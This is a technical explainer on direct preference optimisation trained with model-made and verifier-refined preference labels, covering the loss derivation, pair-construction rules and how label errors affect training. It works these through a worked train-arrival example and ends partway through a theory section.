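# Verifier-refined preference data and direct preference optimisation on a model's own outputs: quality and consistency risks

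## Background: preference pairs, judges, verifiers and the DPO loss

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between responses. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and multiplying these probabilities along a response gives the probability of the whole response. DPO uses preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two responses, one labelled chosen (better) and the other rejected (worse). Training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. People used to supply the labels, but now language models often do. Sometimes the model in training writes the responses, scores them and then trains on its own scores. Developers may add a verifier, which checks the responses and changes the set of pairs before training. Labelling with models is inexpensive and often works,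 but it removes the outside check that human labels gave, so a false or inconsistent label can pass into the model's behaviour and then into the next round of labels.

### From human labels to model labels

The older method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare responses, developers fit a reward model (a second network that outputs a number for quality) to the comparisons, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm then tunes the language model to earn a high reward. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) write that RLHF usually takes tens of thousands of human labels or more, and that developers must collect new ones whenever they change the objective. Their alternative, developed at the AI company Anthropic, used human labels for helpfulness but not for harmlessness. To judge harmlessness, a model answered a multiple-choice question about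 which of two responses was better under a written principle, one of about ten. Besides reducing the cost of labelling, Bai and colleagues wanted a way to supervise systems that may come to exceed human ability, and training goals short enough for someone to read. They warned that such automation could obscure how decisions are made.

That work had not tested AI labels directly against human ones. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023), from Google, made that comparison. Human raters preferred summaries from a model trained on AI labels to those of a baseline without preference training 71% of the time. For a model trained on human labels the figure was 73%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Lee and colleagues estimated that the AI labels cost less than a tenth as much. The price gap has since grown. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert,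 2025), a regularly updated textbook, puts the 2026 price of one piece of human preference data at about \$1 to more than \$10, and that of an AI label at less than one cent. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data have high noise and low bias, while synthetic data have low noise and high bias. Synthetic data may not be a good trade for training, because random errors partly cancel over thousands of pairs and systematic errors do not.

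Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that DPO lets developers train on preference pairs with a simple classification loss, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. They closed by asking whether a DPO-trained model could make use of unlabelled prompts by labelling its own responses. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) tried a similar approach in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, using Llama 2 70B, an openly available model from Meta. In each round, the model answered prompts, scored its answers out of five, and was trained with DPO on the resulting pairs. They argued for moving beyond human labels because human performance may limit what such labels can teach, and because a frozen reward model cannot improve alongside the model it trains.

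### Judges, verifiers and oracles

A judge is a language model prompted to score or compare responses for overall quality. A verifier is a model or procedure that checks whether a response is correct or supported, and its verdict determines which pairs enter the training set and how they are labelled.

Suppose a prompt asks when a train arrives if it leaves at 14:50 and the journey takes 2 hours 35 minutes. Response A sets out the addition in clear steps but gets the minutes wrong and ends with 17:15. Response B reads, in full, "It arrives at 17:25." A judge asked which response is better may well pick A, because it is fuller and shows its working. A verifier checks whether each response is correct, so it should reject A and pass B, which gives the opposite preference pair. Judges and verifiers also differ in when they produce a pair. If both responses had given 17:25, a judge could still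 have ranked them for clarity, while a verifier would have passed both and produced no pair. If both had been wrong, a judge asked to pick a winner would still have produced a pair.

In practice, the distinction between verifiers and judges is not always clear. In *When Good Verifiers Go Bad* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, the verifier gives each sampled response a numerical score, and the highest and lowest scorers form the pair, just as they might with a judge. The two differ in what the score is meant to measure. Some verifiers check parts of a response rather than the whole. The one in *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation* (2026) checks whether the evidence supports individual claims in a patient summary.

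Both of those verifiers are separate from the model being trained. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, used one model, with different instructions, to generate answers and to verify them. The verifier returns "correct" or "incorrect", and each pair needs one response with each label. When a model scores its own responses, whether for quality or correctness, this is called self-scoring. Self-scoring could work because checking an answer can be easier than finding one, but whatever caused a mistake may still be there when the same model checks the answer. A separate verifier might make different mistakes, though it requires a second model and introduces errors of its own.

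An oracle is a labeller with access to the true answer. Qi and colleagues worked mainly with Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which each character either always tells the truth or always lies and the solver must work out which. Each puzzle has exactly one solution, so a short program can mark any response without error. Researchers can then train one copy of a model on its own verdicts and another on the oracle's, and compare the two to measure how much imperfect verification harms training. An oracle is available only where the answers are already known. *When Good Verifiers Go Bad* uses ground truth only for controlled baselines and for diagnosis afterwards, not in its own training method.

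### From the Bradley-Terry model to the DPO loss

The mathematics of DPO starts from a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It supposes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

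Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. The probability depends only on the difference in reward, so adding ten to the reward of every response to a prompt would leave the predicted preferences unchanged. Comparisons therefore cannot reveal the absolute level of reward, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book). A preference pair records that the labeller preferred one response to the other, but not whether the preferred response was good.

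The second ingredient is the objective that RLHF already used, which rewards the model for good responses and charges it for drifting:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, the model viewed as a probability distribution over responses, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, a frozen copy of the model that usually dates from just before preference training. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy is penalised for diverging from the reference policy.

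This objective has an exact solution. With the KL term written out, the quantity to maximise is the average of $r - \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the task into minimising the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) - r/\beta$. Now define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $Z(x)$ is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. The quantity to minimise then equals $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and the first reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi = \pi^*$. The best policy is thus the reference policy, reweighted towards responses with high reward.

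The formula is of little direct use, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible text. Rafailov and colleagues got around this by solving for the reward instead. With $x$ and $y$ left out for brevity, the result is

$$r = \beta\,\big(\log Z + \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

Two responses to the same prompt share the $Z$ term, so it cancels in the difference, and the difference is all that the Bradley-Terry model needs. What remains is to put the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$ and to maximise the probability of the labels in the data. Write $y_w$ for the chosen response, $y_l$ for the rejected one, and $h_\theta(y)$ for the value of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ at a response $y$. The loss for a single pair is then

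$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)\,]\big)$$

and training minimises its average over all pairs. The log-ratio $h_\theta$ is the implicit reward, which the loss multiplies by $\beta$. It takes over the job of the separate reward model.

In the DPO loss, $\beta$ sets how strongly a difference in log-ratios between two responses counts as a preference, where a response's log-ratio is the log of its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. At the default of Rafailov and colleagues, 0.1, the log-ratios must differ by 10 to imply a 73% preference. At 0.5, their setting for summarisation, a difference of 2 is enough.

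The derivation leans on assumptions that a model's labels may not meet. DPO inherits the idea that a single number captures the worth of a response, as Liu and colleagues note. A judge that ranks A over B, B over C and C over A has no such number behind its verdicts, and no reward function can reproduce them. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, asked what DPO converges to whether or not the Bradley-Terry model holds. If chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, the policy with the lowest loss is

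$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

At $\beta = 0.1$ the exponent is 10, so a response that appears twice as often among the chosen as among the rejected has its weight multiplied by $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ before normalisation. Real runs may not get near this optimum (Yuan and colleagues used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and stopped early), but training moves the model towards it, and the optimum depends on what the labeller tended to choose, for good or bad reasons.

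### One pair in numbers

In the earlier train question, the correct response B is the chosen response and the longer, wrong response A is the rejected one. The loss depends on four numbers, which are the log-probabilities of each response under the reference policy and under the model partway through training. The values here are invented, and $\beta$ is 0.1.

| Response | Reference policy | Model in training | Implicit reward |
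|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen (B, 17:25) | −6 | −4 | +2 |
| Rejected (A, 17:15) | −40 | −43 | −3 |

Response A has a far lower log-probability mainly because it is longer, and subtracting the reference value removes that effect. The implicit rewards differ by 5, which $\beta$ scales down to 0.5. Since $\sigma(0.5)$ is 0.62, the loss is $-\log 0.62$, or about 0.47. When training starts, the model and the reference policy are identical and every pair has a loss of $\log 2$, or 0.69, so training has reduced the loss on this pair.

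The gradient gives the direction of the next update:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

where $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ are the implicit rewards times $\beta$. A step against this gradient pushes the log-probability of B up from −4 and that of A down from −43. The weight on the push is $\sigma(-0.5) = 0.38$. It was 0.50 at the start and shrinks further as the gap widens, so training spends most of its effort on pairs that the model still orders wrongly. Had a judge marked A as chosen, the loss would have been 0.97, the weight 0.62, and the push would have gone towards 17:15.

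The loss depends only on the difference between the two implicit rewards, so it is the same for the model in the table as for one with log-probabilities of −8 and −47. The second model's implicit rewards are −2 and −7, so the difference is again 5 and the loss is again 0.47, but the correct answer is about seven times less probable than under the reference policy. Lambert describes it as a known weakness of DPO that the probabilities of both responses can fall, as long as the rejected one falls further, and that the freed probability may go to text that appears in neither. The loss also has no input for how sure the labeller was, so a pair that a judge scored 5 against 1 is treated the same as a pair it scored 3.3 against 3.0.

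### On-policy pairs, off-policy pairs and the loop

A pair is on-policy when its responses come from the model it will train, and off-policy when they come from elsewhere, such as other models, human writers or an old public dataset. In the original DPO recipe, Rafailov and colleagues sampled both responses from the reference policy, so the pairs were on-policy. They expected most users to reuse public datasets instead. If the model that generated a dataset was unavailable, they advised first fine-tuning the reference policy on the chosen responses to reduce the mismatch between the two models.

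Whether on-policy or off-policy pairs train better depends on the model. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) argued for on-policy sampling in general, but Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) found exceptions in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization...?*. They had one external preference model label every pair, so that only the origin of the responses varied, and measured win rates against reference answers on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated test of instruction following. Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 24.6% to 34.0% with on-policy pairs, but only to 27.7% with off-policy pairs. Zephyr-7B started at 8.1% and did better with off-policy pairs, reaching 20.8% compared with 13.7% for on-policy pairs. After that first off-policy round, Zephyr gained another 12.5 points from on-policy pairs, but only 3.0 from more off-policy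 pairs. Sun and colleagues' explanation is that a model needs varied responses early on and high-quality ones later.

Pan and colleagues stress coverage, because the DPO loss has no term that raises the probability of a good response that appears in no pair. On-policy pairs, which the model writes for itself, contain only what it already produces with some frequency, unless something in the process adds better text. This limit matters more when the model also does the labelling.

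The process repeats in rounds. In each round, the current model generates several responses to each prompt. A judge, or the same model under a scoring prompt, rates the responses, and the ratings determine the preference pairs. A verifier may then refine the set by relabelling pairs, filtering them out or adding revised responses. DPO trains the model on the resulting pairs, normally with a frozen copy of the model that entered the round as the reference policy, and the trained model starts the next round. The pairs stay fixed within a round, so they become slightly out of date as the model changes, and the next round replaces them. In Yuan and colleagues' version, the model is also the judge, so the judge changes between rounds too. A better model may give better labels, but a bias it acquires can affect both the next round's responses and the scoring that should catch it.

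### Kinds of evidence

Four kinds of evidence bear on how well this loop works. Theoretical work derives the effects of training from assumptions about the labels. It can establish a mechanism, but not how often real labels fit the assumptions. Audits compare the verdicts of judges and verifiers with true answers, with human labels, or with the same judge's verdicts on a second reading. They can measure chosen-response precision, the share of pairs whose chosen response is correct, but not how much a given error rate harms the trained model. Researchers measure that harm with training experiments, in which they train copies of one model on pairs from different labellers (the model alone, a verifier, an oracle) and compare the results on prompts that were not used to build the pairs. These experiments support causal claims at the scale and on the tasks tested. Observation of released and deployed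 models covers the data mixtures and model sizes that developers actually use, but many things change at once in these models. If such a model's answers to one prompt have grown more alike, the preference pairs are only one possible cause.

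## How the pairs are made: self-scoring and verifier refinement

Each rule in this section takes one or more responses to a prompt and produces either preference pairs or nothing. An invented example compares the rules using four model responses to the earlier train question (departure at 14:50, a journey of 2 hours 35 minutes, so arrival at 17:25). The self-score is the model's own rating of a response out of five. The pass rate is the share of repeated checks in which a verifier returned "correct".

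| Response | Content | Self-score | Verifier pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Clear working that ends with 17:15 (wrong) | 4.3 | 0.4 |
| B | "It arrives at 17:25." (right) | 4.0 | 0.9 |
| C | 17:25, with a stray remark about time zones (right) | 3.7 | 0.8 |
| D | "It arrives at 16:25." (wrong) | 2.0 | 0.1 |

### Scoring with a written rubric

Yuan and colleagues have the model rate each response with an additive five-point prompt. A response earns one point for each of five criteria: being relevant; covering a substantial part of the question; usefully answering its basic elements; being clear, well organised and recognisably written by an AI assistant; and showing expert quality with nothing superfluous. The model writes a justification of up to 100 words, then gives the total score. The prompt also includes an instruction to use web search, which the model did not have.

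No point depends directly on the answer being right. Response A is relevant, complete and tidy, so a model that does not redo the sum will give it four points and sometimes five. The model samples its verdicts, so the same response can get different totals on different runs. Yuan and colleagues therefore scored each response three times and took the average. Response A's totals of 4, 4 and 5 average 4.3. Averaging also leaves fewer ties, because a score can take 16 values instead of six.

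For each prompt they sampled four responses and paired the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring, discarding the prompt if the two scores were equal. For the train question, the pair is (A, D), with A chosen. Both responses are wrong, so this is not a preference reversal, but DPO will still raise the probability of 17:15 relative to 16:25. The two correct responses, B and C, are not used in training.

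The model learns to score from seed data that reflects human judgement. Yuan and colleagues first fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written examples of instructions and answers, together with 1,630 examples of scoring. To make the scoring examples, they had a fine-tuned model rate responses that people had already ranked, and kept the ratings whose order agreed with the human ranking. They also removed some of the examples with a score of 4, because too many responses were getting that score. A separate, fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, wrote the new prompts. The first round of DPO used 3,964 pairs and the second used 6,942.

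The same best-against-worst construction works with other rubrics and scorers. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Attributional Style at Scale*, built pairs for a model that rewrites pessimistic explanations of events in a healthier form. An evaluator model rated each rewrite from 1 to 5 on four dimensions, including coherence and constructive coping. A narrow rubric like this makes it harder for a response to win on fluency alone, but someone has to write one for every task.

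### Scoring with the probability of "Yes"

Smaller models often give both responses in a pair the same rubric score. Garg, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *IPO*, avoid most of these ties by asking the model a yes-or-no question about each response and reading the probabilities of the two possible answers from its first output token. The score is

$$p'_{\text{yes}} = \frac{p_{\text{yes}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}}$$

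The model samples four responses. The highest-scoring one becomes the chosen response, and the lowest-scoring one becomes the rejected response. In one example, a correct program for Fibonacci numbers scored 0.67, and the same program with one wrong line added scored 0.35. If the model had answered in words, it would have said only "Yes" and "No", which wouldn't show how close the decision was.

Garg and colleagues compared the two kinds of score on RewardBench, a set of response pairs in which the better response is known. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, ranked 78% of pairs correctly with the "Yes" probability and 50% with the five-point rubric. Part of that gap comes from ties, which do not count as correct. The method's accuracy depends heavily on the question asked. They wrote separate prompts for chat, code, mathematics and safety, and when they deliberately used prompts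 from the wrong category, accuracy on mathematics fell from 56% to 21%, far below chance.

The model also has to score the answer in a single token, so it can't work through the problem first. It would have to give A's 17:15 a low score without adding up the minutes. Models specialised for mathematics did worse at this task than general ones. Garg and colleagues suggest that training on long chains of reasoning had made them less able to follow a strict yes-or-no format.

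### Scoring with the implicit reward

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, do without a scoring prompt. Their method, DICE, starts from a model that has already been through one round of DPO, and uses the implicit reward left over from that round to rank new responses. If $\pi_{t-1}$ is the current model and $\pi_{t-2}$ the model it was trained from, the score in round $t$ is

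$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_{t-1}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{t-2}(y\mid x)} - \alpha\,|y|$$

where $|y|$ is the length of the response in characters and $\alpha$ sets the penalty for length. The model samples $K$ responses to each prompt, and the highest and lowest scores make the pair.

Leaving length aside, a response scores well if the previous round of training made it more probable. In the previous section's worked pair, training had favoured B, and B would be selected again because its implicit reward is +2 and A's is −3. If a judge had marked A as chosen in that round, the same calculation would tend to select A. DICE can extend a preference to new prompts, but it cannot detect that the preference was mistaken.

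Chen and colleagues found and corrected one bias, towards longer responses. Without the length penalty, chosen responses were on average 1,031 characters longer than rejected ones. They searched for the $\alpha$ that brought the average difference closest to zero, and a value of 0.023 reduced it to −21. This balances length across the dataset, but individual pairs may still reward padding. They also mixed in some of the pairs from the first DPO round to keep the model from relying entirely on its own labels. They describe these pairs as human preference data, but the pairs came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset that GPT-4 labelled.

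### Voting over repeated verdicts

All three scores produce a pair for almost any prompt, but a verifier may not. Its verdicts are noisy, so Qi and colleagues query it $n$ times about each response and compute $\hat p$, the share of "correct" verdicts. They label a response positive if $\hat p \ge \tau$ and negative if $\hat p \le 1-\tau$, where $\tau$ is a threshold, and discard the rest. Each pair has one positive and one negative response.

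At $\tau = 0.7$, B and C are positive, D is negative, and A falls in between. This gives two pairs, (B, D) and (C, D), and excludes A, the self-scoring rule's favourite. At 0.6, which Qi and colleagues usually used, A would count as negative, adding the pairs (B, A) and (C, A). These pairs are arguably more useful, since 17:15 is a wrong answer that the model scores highly. A strict threshold gives cleaner labels partly by removing the borderline errors that the model has most to learn from.

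Repeating the verifier's check reduces the effect of random errors but not systematic ones. Suppose a wrong response has a 40% chance of passing any one check. With 16 checks, it needs 12 passes to reach a pass rate of 0.7, which happens about 0.5% of the time if the checks are independent. But if the verifier makes the same error that produced the response, the chance of passing each check might be 90%, and using 16 checks then raises the chance of a positive label to 98%.

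Measurements by Qi and colleagues suggest that the second kind of error is common when a small model checks itself. On 60 puzzles, taking the majority of three verdicts changed the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model, by less than two percentage points under each of four prompts. Accuracy improved as the threshold rose, so the benefit seems to come more from leaving out split votes than from asking again. In another test, at a threshold of 0.6, the same model passed 26 of 50 correct responses and 21 of 50 incorrect ones, so only 55% of the responses it passed were correct.

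In the same test, Gemma marked 24 of the 50 correct responses as incorrect. A correct response that narrowly misses the positive threshold is just discarded, but one that gets enough "incorrect" verdicts can become the rejected response in a pair, and DPO then trains the model against a correct answer.

### Filtering by score margin or by confidence

In *When Good Verifiers Go Bad*, the learner writes four responses to a question about an image, and a larger model, such as Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, scores each one. If we use the pass rates in the example as the scores $s$, the highest- and lowest-scoring responses form the candidate pair (B, D). The next step is to choose which candidate pairs to keep.

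A margin filter keeps a pair if the scores are far enough apart:

$$s(y_w) - s(y_l) \ge \delta$$

A confidence gate, which the paper calls asymmetric acceptance gating, uses only the score of the chosen response:

$$s(y_w) \ge \tau$$

With $\delta = 0.5$ and $\tau = 0.9$, both rules keep (B, D), which has a margin of 0.8 and a chosen score of 0.9. The gate drops (C, D) because C scores only 0.8.

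On a second, harder prompt, the best response has a pass rate of 0.6 and the worst 0.0. The margin is 0.6, so the filter keeps the pair, but the gate and a vote at 0.7 both drop it. If pass rates were accurate probabilities, the chosen response would have a 40% chance of being wrong. The margin is large because the rejected response never passes, so it gives little evidence about whether training should make the chosen response more probable.

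Let $p(z)$ be the probability that the chosen response in pair $z$ is correct. If a rule keeps a fixed share of the pairs, its expected chosen-response precision is the average of $p(z)$ over the pairs it keeps, which is highest when it keeps the pairs with the largest $p(z)$. Because $p(z)$ is unknown during training, the gate uses the verifier's score instead. The scores need not be accurate probabilities, provided they rank the pairs in order of $p(z)$. Developers can therefore keep, say, the top 60% of pairs by chosen score instead of setting a fixed threshold.

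The ordering assumption held up well in one audit, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro scored a small Qwen model's responses. Before filtering, the chosen response was correct in 52% of pairs. Keeping the 40% of pairs with the highest chosen scores raised this to 87%, while keeping the 40% with the largest margins lowered it to 47%. The threshold mattered little. In a separate pool of 230 pairs from the same two models, a gate at 0.5 kept 132 pairs and a gate at 0.99 kept 119, so only 13 chosen responses scored in between. This makes the gate easy to set, but it also means that Gemini's scores seldom indicated uncertainty, and a gate can't remove an incorrect response that gets a high score.

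The gate doesn't check the rejected response's score. If a third prompt has a top score of 0.95 and a bottom score of 0.6, the gate keeps the pair even though the rejected response is probably right as well. A margin filter at 0.5 would drop it. A dual threshold, which requires a high score for the chosen response and a low one for the rejected response, addresses both problems but discards more pairs at any given setting. Voting already does this, since at $\tau = 0.7$ the chosen response has at least 0.7 and the rejected one at most 0.3. Another option is to keep every pair and multiply its loss by the chosen score, so that (B, D) has weight 0.9 and the pair from the second prompt has weight 0.6.

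None of these filters can improve the responses. For the same two models, 42% of prompts had no correct response among the four samples, so the best the verifier can do on those prompts is reject all four.

### Making pairs from revisions

Revision adds new text to the dataset. The verifier of Qi and colleagues writes a critique before its verdict, so when it fails A, it can also point out that 50 minutes plus 35 minutes is 1 hour 25 minutes. Using a third prompt, the same model then rewrites the response based on the question and the critique. The verifier checks the new version, and the process repeats for up to four rounds. A pair enters the dataset only when a version that fails is immediately followed by one that passes. In this example, the corrected response, A′, is chosen and A is rejected.

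The pair (A′, A) has an advantage over (B, A) because A′ and A share most of their wording, so more of the training update goes towards the arithmetic. B and A differ in length, layout and tone as well as arrival time, and DPO will respond to all of these differences.

Revision can also turn right answers into wrong ones. After one revision step on 100 puzzle responses, Gemma 3 4B had corrected 27 wrong answers and spoiled 12 right ones. For the 1B version, the two numbers were close to equal, particularly on harder puzzles. A spoiled answer becomes a reversed pair only if the verifier fails the right version and then passes the wrong one. These two mistakes can have the same cause, so they may occur together more often than independent mistakes, which would fairly rarely coincide. For example, if the right answer is 17:25 but the verifier calculates 17:15, it will fail the right answer,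 explain why, and then pass a revision that gives 17:15.

In *SGPO*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2025) guide the revision with a reference answer instead of a verdict. The model first answers a small set of prompts, and GPT-4 Turbo rewrites each answer with a good reference answer beside it. GPT-4 Turbo is instructed to stay close to the original wording and not to exceed the quality of the reference. The researchers then remove rewrites with outlying perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is under the model. They train the model to produce the remaining rewrites from its own first answers, and hide the reference during this training because the model could otherwise copy it.

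In the second stage, the model answers a larger set of prompts and revises its own answers, now with access to the reference answer. Every revision becomes the chosen response and its original the rejected one, and DPO trains the model on these pairs. Lee, Jo and colleagues keep the changes small so that the chosen responses are ones the model could plausibly have written. Although the model generates the pairs itself, the method still needs a good reference answer for every prompt, unlike the other rules in this section.

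Because individual pairs are not checked, a bad revision enters training as a reversed preference. If every revision in Qi and colleagues' test had counted as an improvement, 12 of the 100 pairs would have been reversed, and 61 would have paired two right answers or two wrong ones. Reference answers should make revision safer than that. The evidence offered is that GPT-4 Turbo preferred the rewrites to the original answers about 87% of the time, but it had written the rewrites itself, and the figure does not cover the trained model's revisions in the second stage.

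*Refine-n-Judge* (Cayir, Tao and colleagues, 2025) adds a judging step after each revision. A single model, such as Llama 3.3 70B, writes feedback on the current answer, revises it, and then compares the two versions for accuracy, completeness, clarity, conciseness and relevance. If the model judges the revision better, it repeats the process on that version. Otherwise, it stops and keeps the current answer. The process is capped at ten rounds and took 3.4 on average. To limit known judge biases, Cayir and colleagues swap the order of the two answers and penalise length.

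The output is a chain of answers, each of which beat the one before it. Cayir and colleagues trained only on the last answer, by ordinary supervised fine-tuning, but they present the chains as preference data, and each step would serve as a pair for DPO. A chain of four answers gives three neighbouring pairs, or six pairs if each answer is assumed to beat all the earlier ones. The judge never compares the last answer with the first, so the longer-range pairs assume that its preferences are consistent.

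If the chain starts from A, every step can improve the presentation and the answer can still be 17:15 at the end, because the judge compares overall quality. The judge does guard against revisions that it rates as worse. Cayir and colleagues show an example in which, without the judge, the answers simply grow longer.

In their strongest result, GPT-4 preferred the refined answer to the best of ten fresh samples from the same model 98.4% of the time. This supports the idea that revision produces text that sampling alone rarely does. It is weaker evidence about correctness, because GPT-4 may have favoured the same qualities as the judge used during refinement. On a task of finding acronyms, scored for accuracy, refined answers reached 81.2% and single-attempt answers 74.8%, a much more modest gain.

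### Checking a response claim by claim

A verdict on the whole response suits a question with one answer. A patient summary may contain 20 statements, most of them true. VERI-DPO, the method in *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation*, therefore splits each summary into sentence-level claims, retrieves passages from the patient's record for each claim, and has a fine-tuned 8B medical model label it. "Supported" means that the evidence establishes the claim, "Not Supported" that the evidence contradicts it, and "Not Addressed" that the evidence does not settle it. If the three labels occur $n_A$, $n_B$ and $n_C$ times among $n$ claims, the score of the summary is

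$$U = n_A - 3n_B - 0.5\,n_C + 0.25\min(n, 12) - 2\,(d\,n) - 2m$$

where $d$ is the fraction of duplicated text and $m$ counts stock phrases about the summary itself. A contradicted claim costs as much as three supported claims earn. The term with the minimum rewards a summary for making checkable claims, up to 12 of them.

A pair must then meet four conditions:

- The chosen summary scores at least 2 points more than the rejected one.
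- The two summaries differ by at most six claims.
- The chosen summary has at most two claims labelled "Not Supported", and at most one of these is a high-confidence label.
- The rejected summary has at least one high-confidence "Not Supported" label.

Limiting the difference in the number of claims helps prevent a preference for short, vague summaries. If the method counted only errors, a summary of two vague sentences with no errors would score better than a full one with one error, and DPO would train the model to write less.

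The train question illustrates the scoring, with the question itself as the evidence. Response A makes four claims: the departure time, the length of the journey, the time after two hours, and the arrival at 17:15. Three are supported and one is contradicted, so it scores $3 - 3 + 1 = 1$. Response B makes one supported claim and scores 1.25, only 0.25 more than A, so the pair (B, A) fails. Response D makes one contradicted claim and scores −2.75, so (B, D) passes if the verifier is confident about the contradiction. Partial credit makes sense for summaries, where one error among many facts is minor, but works badly for arithmetic problems, where the final answer is what matters.

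Individual labels are unreliable. On the development data, only 29% of the high-confidence "Not Supported" labels were right, and these labels caught 18% of the unsupported claims. They are still informative, because only about 8% of all claims were unsupported, and some of the noise cancels over a whole summary. Chosen summaries averaged 0.5 claims that the verifier labelled "Not Supported", against 4.8 for rejected ones. The conclusion that the rejected summaries are worse is more credible than any single label. But systematic errors don't cancel. If the search regularly misses one kind of record, such as procedure notes, every summary that mentions procedures will lose points. The method also gives every claim equal weight, so a summary that omits the main diagnosis can win if it includes enough minor facts.

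### Costs in compute and discarded prompts

The published settings give a rough idea of how much compute each rule requires. The calls differ in size, since a written critique takes far more compute than a one-token verdict.

| Rule | Work per prompt | When it yields no pair |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric, Yuan and colleagues | 4 responses, 12 written ratings | Top and bottom scores are equal |
| "Yes" probability, Garg and colleagues | 4 responses, 4 one-token ratings | Almost never |
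| Implicit reward, Chen and colleagues | $K$ responses, each read by two models | Almost never |
| Vote, Qi and colleagues | 8 responses, 128 written verdicts | No clear pass, or no clear fail |
| Margin or gate, *When Good Verifiers Go Bad* | 4 responses, 4 scores from a larger model | Score below the threshold |
| Revision with a verifier, Qi and colleagues | Up to 4 rounds of critique and rewriting per response | No failed version leads directly to a passed one |
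| SGPO | 1 response, 1 revision, 1 reference answer | Never |
| Refine-n-Judge | About 10 calls, at most 30 | First revision loses, unless the loser is used as a rejected response |
| VERI-DPO | 8 summaries, one verdict per claim | Any of the four conditions fails |

Voting takes a lot of compute because the number of verifier passes is the number of responses times the number of checks on each. Even so, Qi and colleagues found that extra verifier passes were usually a better use of compute than extra responses. Claim-level checking also takes a lot of compute. VERI-DPO generated 17,280 summaries from 2,160 prompts and kept 1,513 pairs, covering about 70% of the prompts. If each summary had 18 claims, roughly the figure for the untrained model on the test set, the verifier would have given about 300,000 verdicts, or about 200 for every pair kept.

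Discarded prompts are not a random sample. Consider a perfect verifier and a model that solves a certain prompt with probability $q$. Eight responses contain at least one success and one failure with probability

$$1 - q^8 - (1-q)^8$$

At $q = 0.5$ this is 99%, at $q = 0.05$ it is 34%, and at $q = 0.01$ it is only 8%. Very easy prompts drop out at the same rates, which does little harm, but losing hard prompts leaves less training data where the model most needs to improve. Imperfect verifiers with strict thresholds reduce the data further, and Qi and colleagues ran short of pairs at a threshold of 0.8. Best-against-worst scoring keeps the hard prompts, but often by preferring one wrong answer to another. Revision needs only a failed answer to start from, so it can recover some hard prompts, as long as the model can find the correction and the verifier passes it.

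## Theory: what false and self-made labels do to training

### Four kinds of pair

Suppose a model gets 30% of its answers right, and a verifier passes 80% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, 24 are right and pass, 21 are wrong and pass, 6 are right and fail, and 49 are wrong and fail. A chosen response comes from the 45 that passed, so it has a 24/45, or 53%, chance of being right. A rejected response comes from the 55 that failed, so it has a 6/55, or 11%, chance. If the two responses are independent, multiplying the probabilities gives the first column of figures below. Each of the other two columns uses a different value for one of the verifier's rates.

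| Chosen against rejected | Passes 80% of right, 30% of wrong | Passes 80% of right, 10% of wrong | Passes 100% of right, 30% of wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right against wrong | 47.5% | 70.7% | 58.8% |
| Wrong against wrong | 41.6% | 20.6% | 41.2% |
| Right against right | 5.8% | 6.7% | 0% |
| Wrong against right (reversal) | 5.1% | 2.0% | 0% |

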